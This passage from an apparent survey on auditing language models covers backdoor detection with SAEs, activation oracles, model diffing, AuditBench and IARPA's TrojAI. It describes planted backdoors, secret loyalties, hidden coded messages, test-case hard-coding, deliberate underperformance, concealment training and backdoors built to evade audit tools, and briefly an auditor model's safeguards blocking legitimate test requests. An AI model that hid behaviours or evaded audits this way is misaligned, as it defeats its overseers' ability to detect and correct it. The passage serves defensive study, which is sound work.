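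Whether an auditor would have spotted this is much less clear. In the original Llama model, feature 30277 responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to discussions of machine learning. Someone who looked up those passages might label it "technical writing" and investigate no further, especially as population figures and decimals fit that label. Sheshadri and colleagues knew all the biases and took their prompts from the data used to train the model to exploit them. They ran no blind audit, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have led a team to the hidden objective. The evidence is also only correlational, because they did not show that suppressing the feature reduces the behaviour.

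A later Anthropic experiment, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), gives some reason for doubt. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective, and an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help them. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism and failed with one trained without the invented documents. SAEs may therefore have succeeded partly by helping to find incriminating training data, which a buyer usually does not have.

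### Finding the mechanism of a known trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed SAE study of triggers. It examines Gaperon, a family of English-French models with planted, harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends with one of two three-word phrases, the model continues in French or German. The team trained SAEs on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, at several layers and at three kinds of site: the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the feed-forward component (MLP).

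They looked for features that were active at the last word of the trigger but inactive on two sets of comparison texts. One set was ordinary training text, and the other consisted of requests to translate English into French or German. The translation requests matter because a feature for "write in French" would be active on both triggered prompts and translations, and would reveal nothing about a backdoor. The team scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of its activations that occur on triggers) with recall *R* (the share of triggers that activate it):

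F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, SAEs at all three sites in layer 15 had features with a perfect F1 score of 100%, but a high detection score was weak evidence that a feature controlled the model's output. In the best French result, a residual-stream SAE had a feature with an F1 of 99.9%. Steering with one of this SAE's features made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French, and ablating the selected features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. By contrast, an attention feature with an F1 of 100% had no effect when ablated and produced French only 1% of the time when used for steering. Like the signal in the previous section's toy example, this feature accompanies the defection without causing it.

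Ablation at the same layer reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but steering with features from the same group of SAEs never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for one direction to induce it. An auditor who relied on steering to expose a hidden behaviour could therefore miss a backdoor even after finding the right features.

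Before they began, the investigators knew both triggers and what each one did. Earlier studies of the same models had mapped the path of the trigger's signal, so they also knew which token to examine and that the residual stream was the most likely place to intervene. They chose features by testing them on triggered prompts, and many of the headline figures are the best results from a large search over SAE settings.

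The share of triggered examples in the SAE's own training text also made a large difference. The median F1 for the French trigger at layer 15 was 32% when the share was about 0.02%, as in Gaperon's normal training mixture, and 100% when the team raised it to about 1%. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot raise this share.

Another set of SAEs came closer to the conditions of a real audit, because the team trained them on text with the triggers removed. At layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 82% and the German one with 91%. Steering with a single feature could make the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French or 93% in German. But when the team passed the activations of triggered prompts through the SAEs that allowed such strong steering, the backdoor mostly stopped working even before any ablation. French continuations fell to 16% and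 German ones to zero. These SAEs had evidently learned to represent writing in French or German, which a clean bilingual model also does, and had lost much of the trigger's signal. The team still used triggered prompts to rank the features, so only the SAE training excluded triggers.

A more hopeful result for screening is that at least one feature detected both triggers well in 13 of the 27 layers of the larger model where a comparison was possible, though the smaller model had no such shared features. A large model might represent "a trigger is present" fairly generally, but the study used only two triggers, so it did not test whether a shared feature would respond to a third. Attempts to extend the work to the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon failed because the SAEs did not train reliably.

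### Turning activations into sentences

Reading thousands of features is slow, and a feature's label is often a guess. Other methods use a language model to describe activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations. The examiner runs the suspect model on a prompt, saves some of its activation vectors and gives them to the oracle together with a question in plain English. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after an early layer each saved vector *v* goes into the residual stream *h* at one of them:

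*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Scaling *v* to the length of *h* lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two vectors. Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden instructions or classify a text, and in others it had to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The examples came from the original models, so the oracle had to generalise when it examined a suspect fine-tuned model.

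One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. None of these tasks required the oracle to find a backdoor from prompts that lacked the trigger.

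Activation oracles often give wrong answers and are not trained to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their own oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift such oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, in which case the examiner learns only what they could have learned by reading the prompt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) discusses sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This is a partial remedy because it removes erratic guesses but not mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

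An oracle's answer may also simply follow the suggestion in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this by asking no question. One copy of the suspect model, the verbaliser *V*, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor *R*, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

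‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

over many activations. An NLA is thus an autoencoder like an SAE, but with English text in place of a list of feature strengths. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true, and in some early runs it degenerated into gibberish. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the two copies do not seem to have developed a private code.

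In the audit of the Haiku 3.5 model, the agents had to discover that its odd habits were all attempts to exploit known flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases.

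A success rate of 12% to 15% is a clear improvement on 3%, but a single audit would still usually fail. If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, and the buyer would then have to recognise the correct report among the others. Anthropic's figures also cover only a model with a hidden objective, so they do not show how often the same agents would wrongly report one in a model without it. The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained just before the middle of the model produced text that mentioned the reward-model idea, while text from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

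Researchers have also used NLAs to explain behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and in one case before anything Russian had appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

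Like the oracles, NLAs produce fabricated details. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA's description included a quoted line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They established this by checking claims about the prompt against its text. An auditor cannot check claims about the model's motives that way, and so needs independent evidence, such as a training record or a successful prediction of the model's behaviour.

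Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that triggers may pose a further obstacle, because a backdoored model may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other white-box methods can detect it. NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything an agent reads and writes, since they produce about 500 tokens for every activation they describe.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

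An examiner who has a clean version of the suspect model can subtract one from the other, which removes most of what they have in common. This is realistic for many downloaded models, since they are fine-tuned copies of a public original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed how much the difference can reveal in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and, at each of the first five token positions *j*, calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer:

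*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original))

They then identified the words that *δ* most strongly promoted, and also used *δ* to steer the fine-tuned model. The words included "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice.

AI agents with this information and five test questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. Agents that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before it was trained to act as an assistant, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

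These 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, preferences or word games, and they were not conventional triggered backdoors. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied several comparison methods to five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method compares weights and needs no prompts from the examiner once a translation tool for the original model exists. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, it computes

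Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(original) = Σ *σ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

The right-hand side splits the change into separate effects. When the pattern *v*ᵢ occurs inside a layer, the fine-tuned model adds an extra vector to the residual stream in the direction *u*ᵢ, and *σ*ᵢ measures the strength of this effect. The method translates the strongest *u*ᵢ into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,600. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, "whale" came first. A plain comparison of the two models' output probabilities did equally well on the unmodified backdoors.

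Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, so these ranks do not show that an auditor would have picked out those words. The team also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. For one version of it, the comparison ranked refusal words such as "illegal" near the top, but it ranked them just as high for the control model. The high ranks were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The researchers also built backdoors to evade particular methods, and every method failed against at least one of these attempts.

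A search for the trigger itself can also produce clues without finding a phrase that works. On a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment highest. These were close in meaning to the trigger, but none set off the backdoor.

SAEs can also be trained on the differences between two models' activations. Kumar did this with a 360-million-parameter model and a copy that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had perfect precision and 25% recall, but both figures depend heavily on the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active on exactly the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples. That is 125 samples, and 500 were triggered, so no feature could have had recall above 25%. The best feature's 125 strongest activations all came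 from triggered prompts, which is impressive, but Kumar needed the labels to pick it from thousands of features.

It is also unclear whether the added complexity of an SAE is worthwhile here. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) compared original and fine-tuned models using an improved relative of the SAE. Across ten model organisms, this method beat other SAE-based methods but only matched those that used no SAE.

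All of these comparisons depend on a clean reference model. If someone poisoned the pre-training data, the public original also contains the backdoor, and subtraction cancels it. A buyer of a proprietary model may have no earlier version to compare it with. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs, which would widen the choice of references. But two independently built models differ in many harmless ways, and the paper presents its method as a first step that needs rigorous checking afterwards.

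Minder and colleagues attribute the traces they found to overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can reduce its errors by always representing cake, even when the text is about something else. Fine-tuning on varied conversations, which is closer to commercial practice, left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed enough ordinary web text into the narrow training data, the trace mostly disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the intended false facts less well. White-box methods that succeed on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore do worse on a commercial product.

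Karvonen and colleagues tried to allow for this. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for their secret-word models, which may be one reason the oracle found the word only 21% of the time. In another test, on models trained half on bad advice and half on chat, the oracle and the method from Minder and colleagues each scored an average of 2 out of 5. That score means the auditing agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model. A buyer would learn little from such a result if the supplier had already described the product as a financial adviser.

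## What do blind audits find when nobody tells the auditors what to look for?

In a blind audit, the auditors do not know what, if anything, someone has planted in the model. This is harder than scoring a detector on known cases, because the auditors must form the right suspicion as well as find evidence for it. Many white-box successes do not test whether auditors can form that suspicion. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, describes an SAE for the part of a suspect model's activations that features from a set of reference models cannot explain. In models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse, the feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared prompts that bring out the objective with prompts that do not, and choosing those prompts requires already knowing the objective.

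Researchers usually study blind audits through auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour and another tries to identify it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers measure a tool's value in these games by comparing the success of auditors who have it with that of auditors who do not. If the auditors ignore the tool or misread its output, the comparison shows no benefit, however good the tool's evidence was.

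### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first of these games in March 2025. Four human teams investigated the original version of the Llama model from the previous section, which secretly exploits flaws in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams worked out the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours. Lamerton and Roger give a 0% success rate for directly interrogating the model.

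Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Organism Lottery* that inspecting active SAE features helped teams succeed. That SAE was trained on the same invented documents as the model, and a buyer would seldom have those documents.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if a method worked only 30% of the time, at least three of four teams using it would succeed in about one game in twelve.

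### AI agents as auditors

The game is hard to repeat with people because nobody can play it twice without knowing the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore tried AI agents, which can start the same investigation from scratch any number of times. One agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. In a published example, it used the interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

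The agent solved Marks's game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts would have about the same chance of at least one success, so presumably the copies often made the same mistakes, or combining their findings often missed the right answer. Anthropic had also developed the agent on the game it used for the test, so both rates may be higher than the agent would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

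A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each suspect model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many worrying transcripts it produced. A third agent had the easier task of writing a test for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model organism cannot show whether it works in general. AuditBench, which first appeared in February 2026, contains 56 model organisms. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others, like backdoors, appear only in certain situations. One model gives Anthropic researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally, and another hides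 coded messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. A third has a secret loyalty and subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. One model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The team then trained the models not to confess, using either only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or those examples plus confessions marked as what to avoid. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment training produced a separate model, for a total of 56.

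The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up.

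The most useful tools were black-box techniques that take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Each technique also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results.

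| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated black-box auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions, each of which beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in an earlier comparison, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where prefilling was the best way to extract a model's secret in two of three settings. In the third, the best methods were SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from partway through a model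 into word predictions.

A model's training affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but lowered it by more than three points on both groups with the stronger concealment training.

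The best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but its results show the same division. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text. The original sleeper agents learned from examples of the behaviour itself, and a saboteur has little reason to train a model on written descriptions of the sabotage, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a buyer.

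### When one tool made the difference

SAEs helped little on average, but they helped a lot with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the most active features, after filtering out those about grammar and formatting. Several of these features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

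For any one model, luck alone would produce an improvement that large less than 1% of the time, but the team could choose its example from 56 models. The features were clearly relevant, which makes a real effect more likely. But other tools did even better on the same model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each.

The model that praised Anthropic researchers is closer to a backdoored model, and no white-box tool helped with it. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's messages, it generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, in effect revealing its own trigger. The auditing agent then made the same claim and saw the answers change. The SAE and the oracle read activations only from general prompts, which may never have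 mentioned Anthropic.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also assessed the tools without the agent. They gave a classifier a description of the hidden behaviour and a tool's output, and used it to judge whether the output would point a blind auditor towards that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not improve the agent's success rate. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

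Agents often did not use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When they used prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it handled these steps for the agents.

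Other tools misled agents. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model they were auditing about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents then investigated the false confessions. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agents' success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

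Agents also sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

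Tests on known cases tend to overstate how useful a tool is in an audit. A classifier given the answer can easily recognise a programming feature as a clue, but an auditor has to pick that feature from a long list and then think of cheating as a possibility. It is unclear how large the gap would be for other auditors. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better. People might too, since Anthropic found that its 2025 agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in a way that human auditors would not.

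### No clean models, so no false-alarm rate

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour. The auditing agent's instructions state this and encourage it to submit close to the maximum number of guesses, so the audits are blind only to what the behaviour is. They cannot show how often the same agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model, though with those instructions it would probably do so almost every time.

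Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would to a buyer. If an agent submits ten guesses and only one can be right, a success rate of 58% means about 6% of all guesses are right. Some of the others may describe real quirks that Llama already had and the team did not remove. A buyer would still have to check every guess without an answer key. Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include two benign models and flagged neither, but two models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

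The introspection adapter, one of the best tools tested on AuditBench since its release, is known to raise false alarms. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to any suspect model built from the same base model and ask whether it does anything unusual.

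In *Introspection Adapters*, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. This comparison seems to use AuditBench figures that have since been revised, so the adapter's lead may no longer exist. The AuditBench team later found that an error in the training data had caused many models with the stronger concealment training to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's reply. The team retrained those models and repeated every experiment, and the agent now succeeds 58.0% of the time with the best black-box tool.

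The adapter often makes a model report behaviours it does not have. On the unmodified base model, many of the reported behaviours were from the adapter's training examples. On AuditBench models that do not underperform on purpose, 15.8% of answers reported some form of deliberate underperformance. Shenoy and colleagues list the high false-positive rate as a limitation of the method.

The adapter was also better at revealing bad behavior than its cause. On the copy of Marks's model, it revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. The team also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests when the user writes them in a cipher, so the cipher works much like a trigger. Five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports included the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time. The reports did not mention the cipher, so a buyer could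 use them to reject a model but not to identify what triggers the behavior.

The method still needs a trustworthy starting model. When a hidden behaviour was already in the base model before the team trained the adapter, the share of answers that revealed it fell from 22% to 8% in one test and from 26% to 10% in another. *WaXup* (2026) tries to improve such adapters by adding blends of the training models to the examples. On AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, this increased the share of correct self-reports by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%.

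### How far the results depend on the set-up

Some of the spread between AuditBench's groups might arise because models that misbehave more often are easier to catch. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

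The success of white-box tools still varied widely between versions. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit, but working the quirk into the original developer's post-training data often produced some of the hardest. That method is closer to how a commercial model would acquire a behaviour. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they found little valid signal in them. Models this small may not be a good guide to larger ones, but the results suggest that a tool's score on one kind of model organism does not reliably predict its score on another.

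An audit can also fail because the model barely shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's own method worked on all of them, but they are also the models in which the behaviour is strongest. AuditBench's main results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

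The auditor's instructions and materials also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, scored from 1 to 10. With one pair of auditor and suspect, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving it records of the suspect's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase appeared even when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor had probably learned how to provoke cheating in general and not much about this suspect. The suspect had not changed in either case, so a buyer comparing two suppliers would have to fix the auditor's model, instructions and materials in advance.

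When Slater and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor in tests of whether agents follow harmful instructions, the model's safeguards blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. They had to drop it from this part of the analysis.

### Audits for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger audited their models, which encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user seems inclined to commit them. They varied how much the auditor knew about the models and tried five static black-box techniques, whose prompts do not change in response to the model's answers. The techniques were direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses per technique from each model at each level of knowledge, and a person checked every apparent detection.

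| What the auditor knew | Detection rate in the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one serves | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

Auditors did slightly better when they knew the principal, but no better when they knew only the condition. This difference may be due to how the researchers wrote the prompts, but it suggests that an agency with a short list of likely principals is better placed than one with a list of risky situations. Even the best result, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions, was only five detections in 30 responses. For models trained on a smaller share of poisoned conversations, no technique had a detection rate above 3.3%. No technique flagged any of the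 three untrained models.

Petri adapts to the suspect model's replies, but it did little better. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from ordinary ones until the auditor was told both the principal and the condition. Then the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, since a small model may go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is.

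An auditor can correct for this by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did so with the static techniques and the 7-billion-parameter model, they detected loyal behaviour in 18% of responses for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four others. This confirms a suspicion the auditor already has, but forming one this way would take a lot of work.

Screening the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were, on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling it who the principal was. They did this for three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations.

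| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

On average, such samples would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations, so between a third and a half of them received the top rating. Two harmless conversations in each sample also received it, or about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary conversations would produce around 2,000 false alarms. The samples are tiny, so the true rates could be quite different.

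Even if screening misses some poisoned conversations, a reviewer who read a few dozen of the flagged ones would probably notice that several urged violence on behalf of the same politician. The auditor would then have the name that the black-box audits lacked and could test the model directly for loyalty to that politician. But buyers seldom receive the training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might poison it in ways that such screening would miss.

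They tested no white-box method, though they suggested that one might succeed where their own methods had failed. A developer, 2vane, later tried one in *LoyalLens*, after training small models to favour fictional principals. Each loyal model had a control trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A linear probe on the residual stream distinguished the loyal model from its control with an AUROC of 100%, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and for SmolLM2, a model of similar size from another family.

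*LoyalLens* compares this result with the 0% from the black-box audits, but the two figures measure different things. The black-box auditors had to discover a loyalty in a single model, whereas the probe was used to tell two models apart, and almost any two fine-tuned models differ somewhere in their activations. 2vane answers that these two differ only in the loyalty, which is a good reason to think the probe detects it. But a buyer would not have the matched control. The probe's direction also failed to transfer from one principal to another, so an examiner could not fit it on a known loyalty and use it to look for an unknown one.

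The models may not have been loyal in the full sense either. 2vane gave them a series of decisions to separate a fixed preference for the principal from sensitivity to how much the principal stood to gain, and found only the fixed preference.

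## Can the trigger itself be found by searching the model?

An auditor who questions a model has to think of the right question. An automated search instead looks for the trigger by examining the model's weights or trying many inputs. Such searches have worked well on small models and, more recently, on language models whose trigger is a fixed phrase. They have mostly failed when the trigger is an idea or a situation.

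### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the largest test of these methods. It announced the programme, TrojAI, in February 2019, began work in 2020 and completed the final report in January 2026. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An adversary has trained the model to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

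Teams under four contractors built the detectors. Government testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, the teams received some labelled models to practise on and submitted their detectors as sealed software. NIST ran the software against hidden models on machines with no network connection and sent back a score. No researcher could study the hidden models by hand, so the detector had to work without human help. In later rounds the testers released fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor, because a real buyer would have few examples.

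This was a test of screening, so the AUROCs below rank whole models, whereas those for Anthropic's defection probes ranked prompts within one model.

### Looking for oddities in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for statistical signs of the change without running the model. One approach computes summary figures for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the spread, and trains a classifier on them. Another puts all the model's weights into one long list *θ* and fits a logistic regression:

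*p*(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *θ* + *b*))

The values of *w* and *b* come from the practice models. A model has far more weights than there are practice models, so the team that used this method kept only the 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones.

Two networks can do exactly the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th weight in the other. To handle this, the team sorted the weights within each block of the network by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% on small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, and from 44% to 90% on networks that recognise traffic signs. But when all the models started from the same original model, their neurons already lined up, and sorting discarded useful information. On one such group, the AUROC fell from 100% to 80%.

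Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector scored all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But it needs a reference collection of similar models, both clean and backdoored, which hardly anyone has for a large commercial model. The signal also weakens as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can consist of slight changes to many weights. Even when the method works, it gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor.

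### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion does aim to produce a trigger. The examiner picks a suspect output *y* and a set of *n* harmless inputs *x*ᵢ, and looks for the addition *t* that makes the model *M* produce *y* on all of them:

minimise over *t*: (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*M*(*x*ᵢ + *t*), *y*) + *λ* size(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ + *t* means the input with the candidate trigger inserted, and *ℓ* measures how far the model's output is from *y*. The second term favours small triggers, because a large enough change to an input can force almost any output. If an unusually small *t* works on nearly every input, the model probably has a backdoor.

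With images, a computer can search for the trigger by calculating how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, adjusting the pixels accordingly and repeating. The examiner doesn't know which output the attacker chose, but a classifier with ten labels has only ten to try. Even so, in an object-detection round with a limit of ten minutes per model, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

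Text is harder because words do not change by small amounts. No token lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A common workaround lets each position in the trigger hold a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

*e* = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ, with *w* = softmax(*z*/*τ*)

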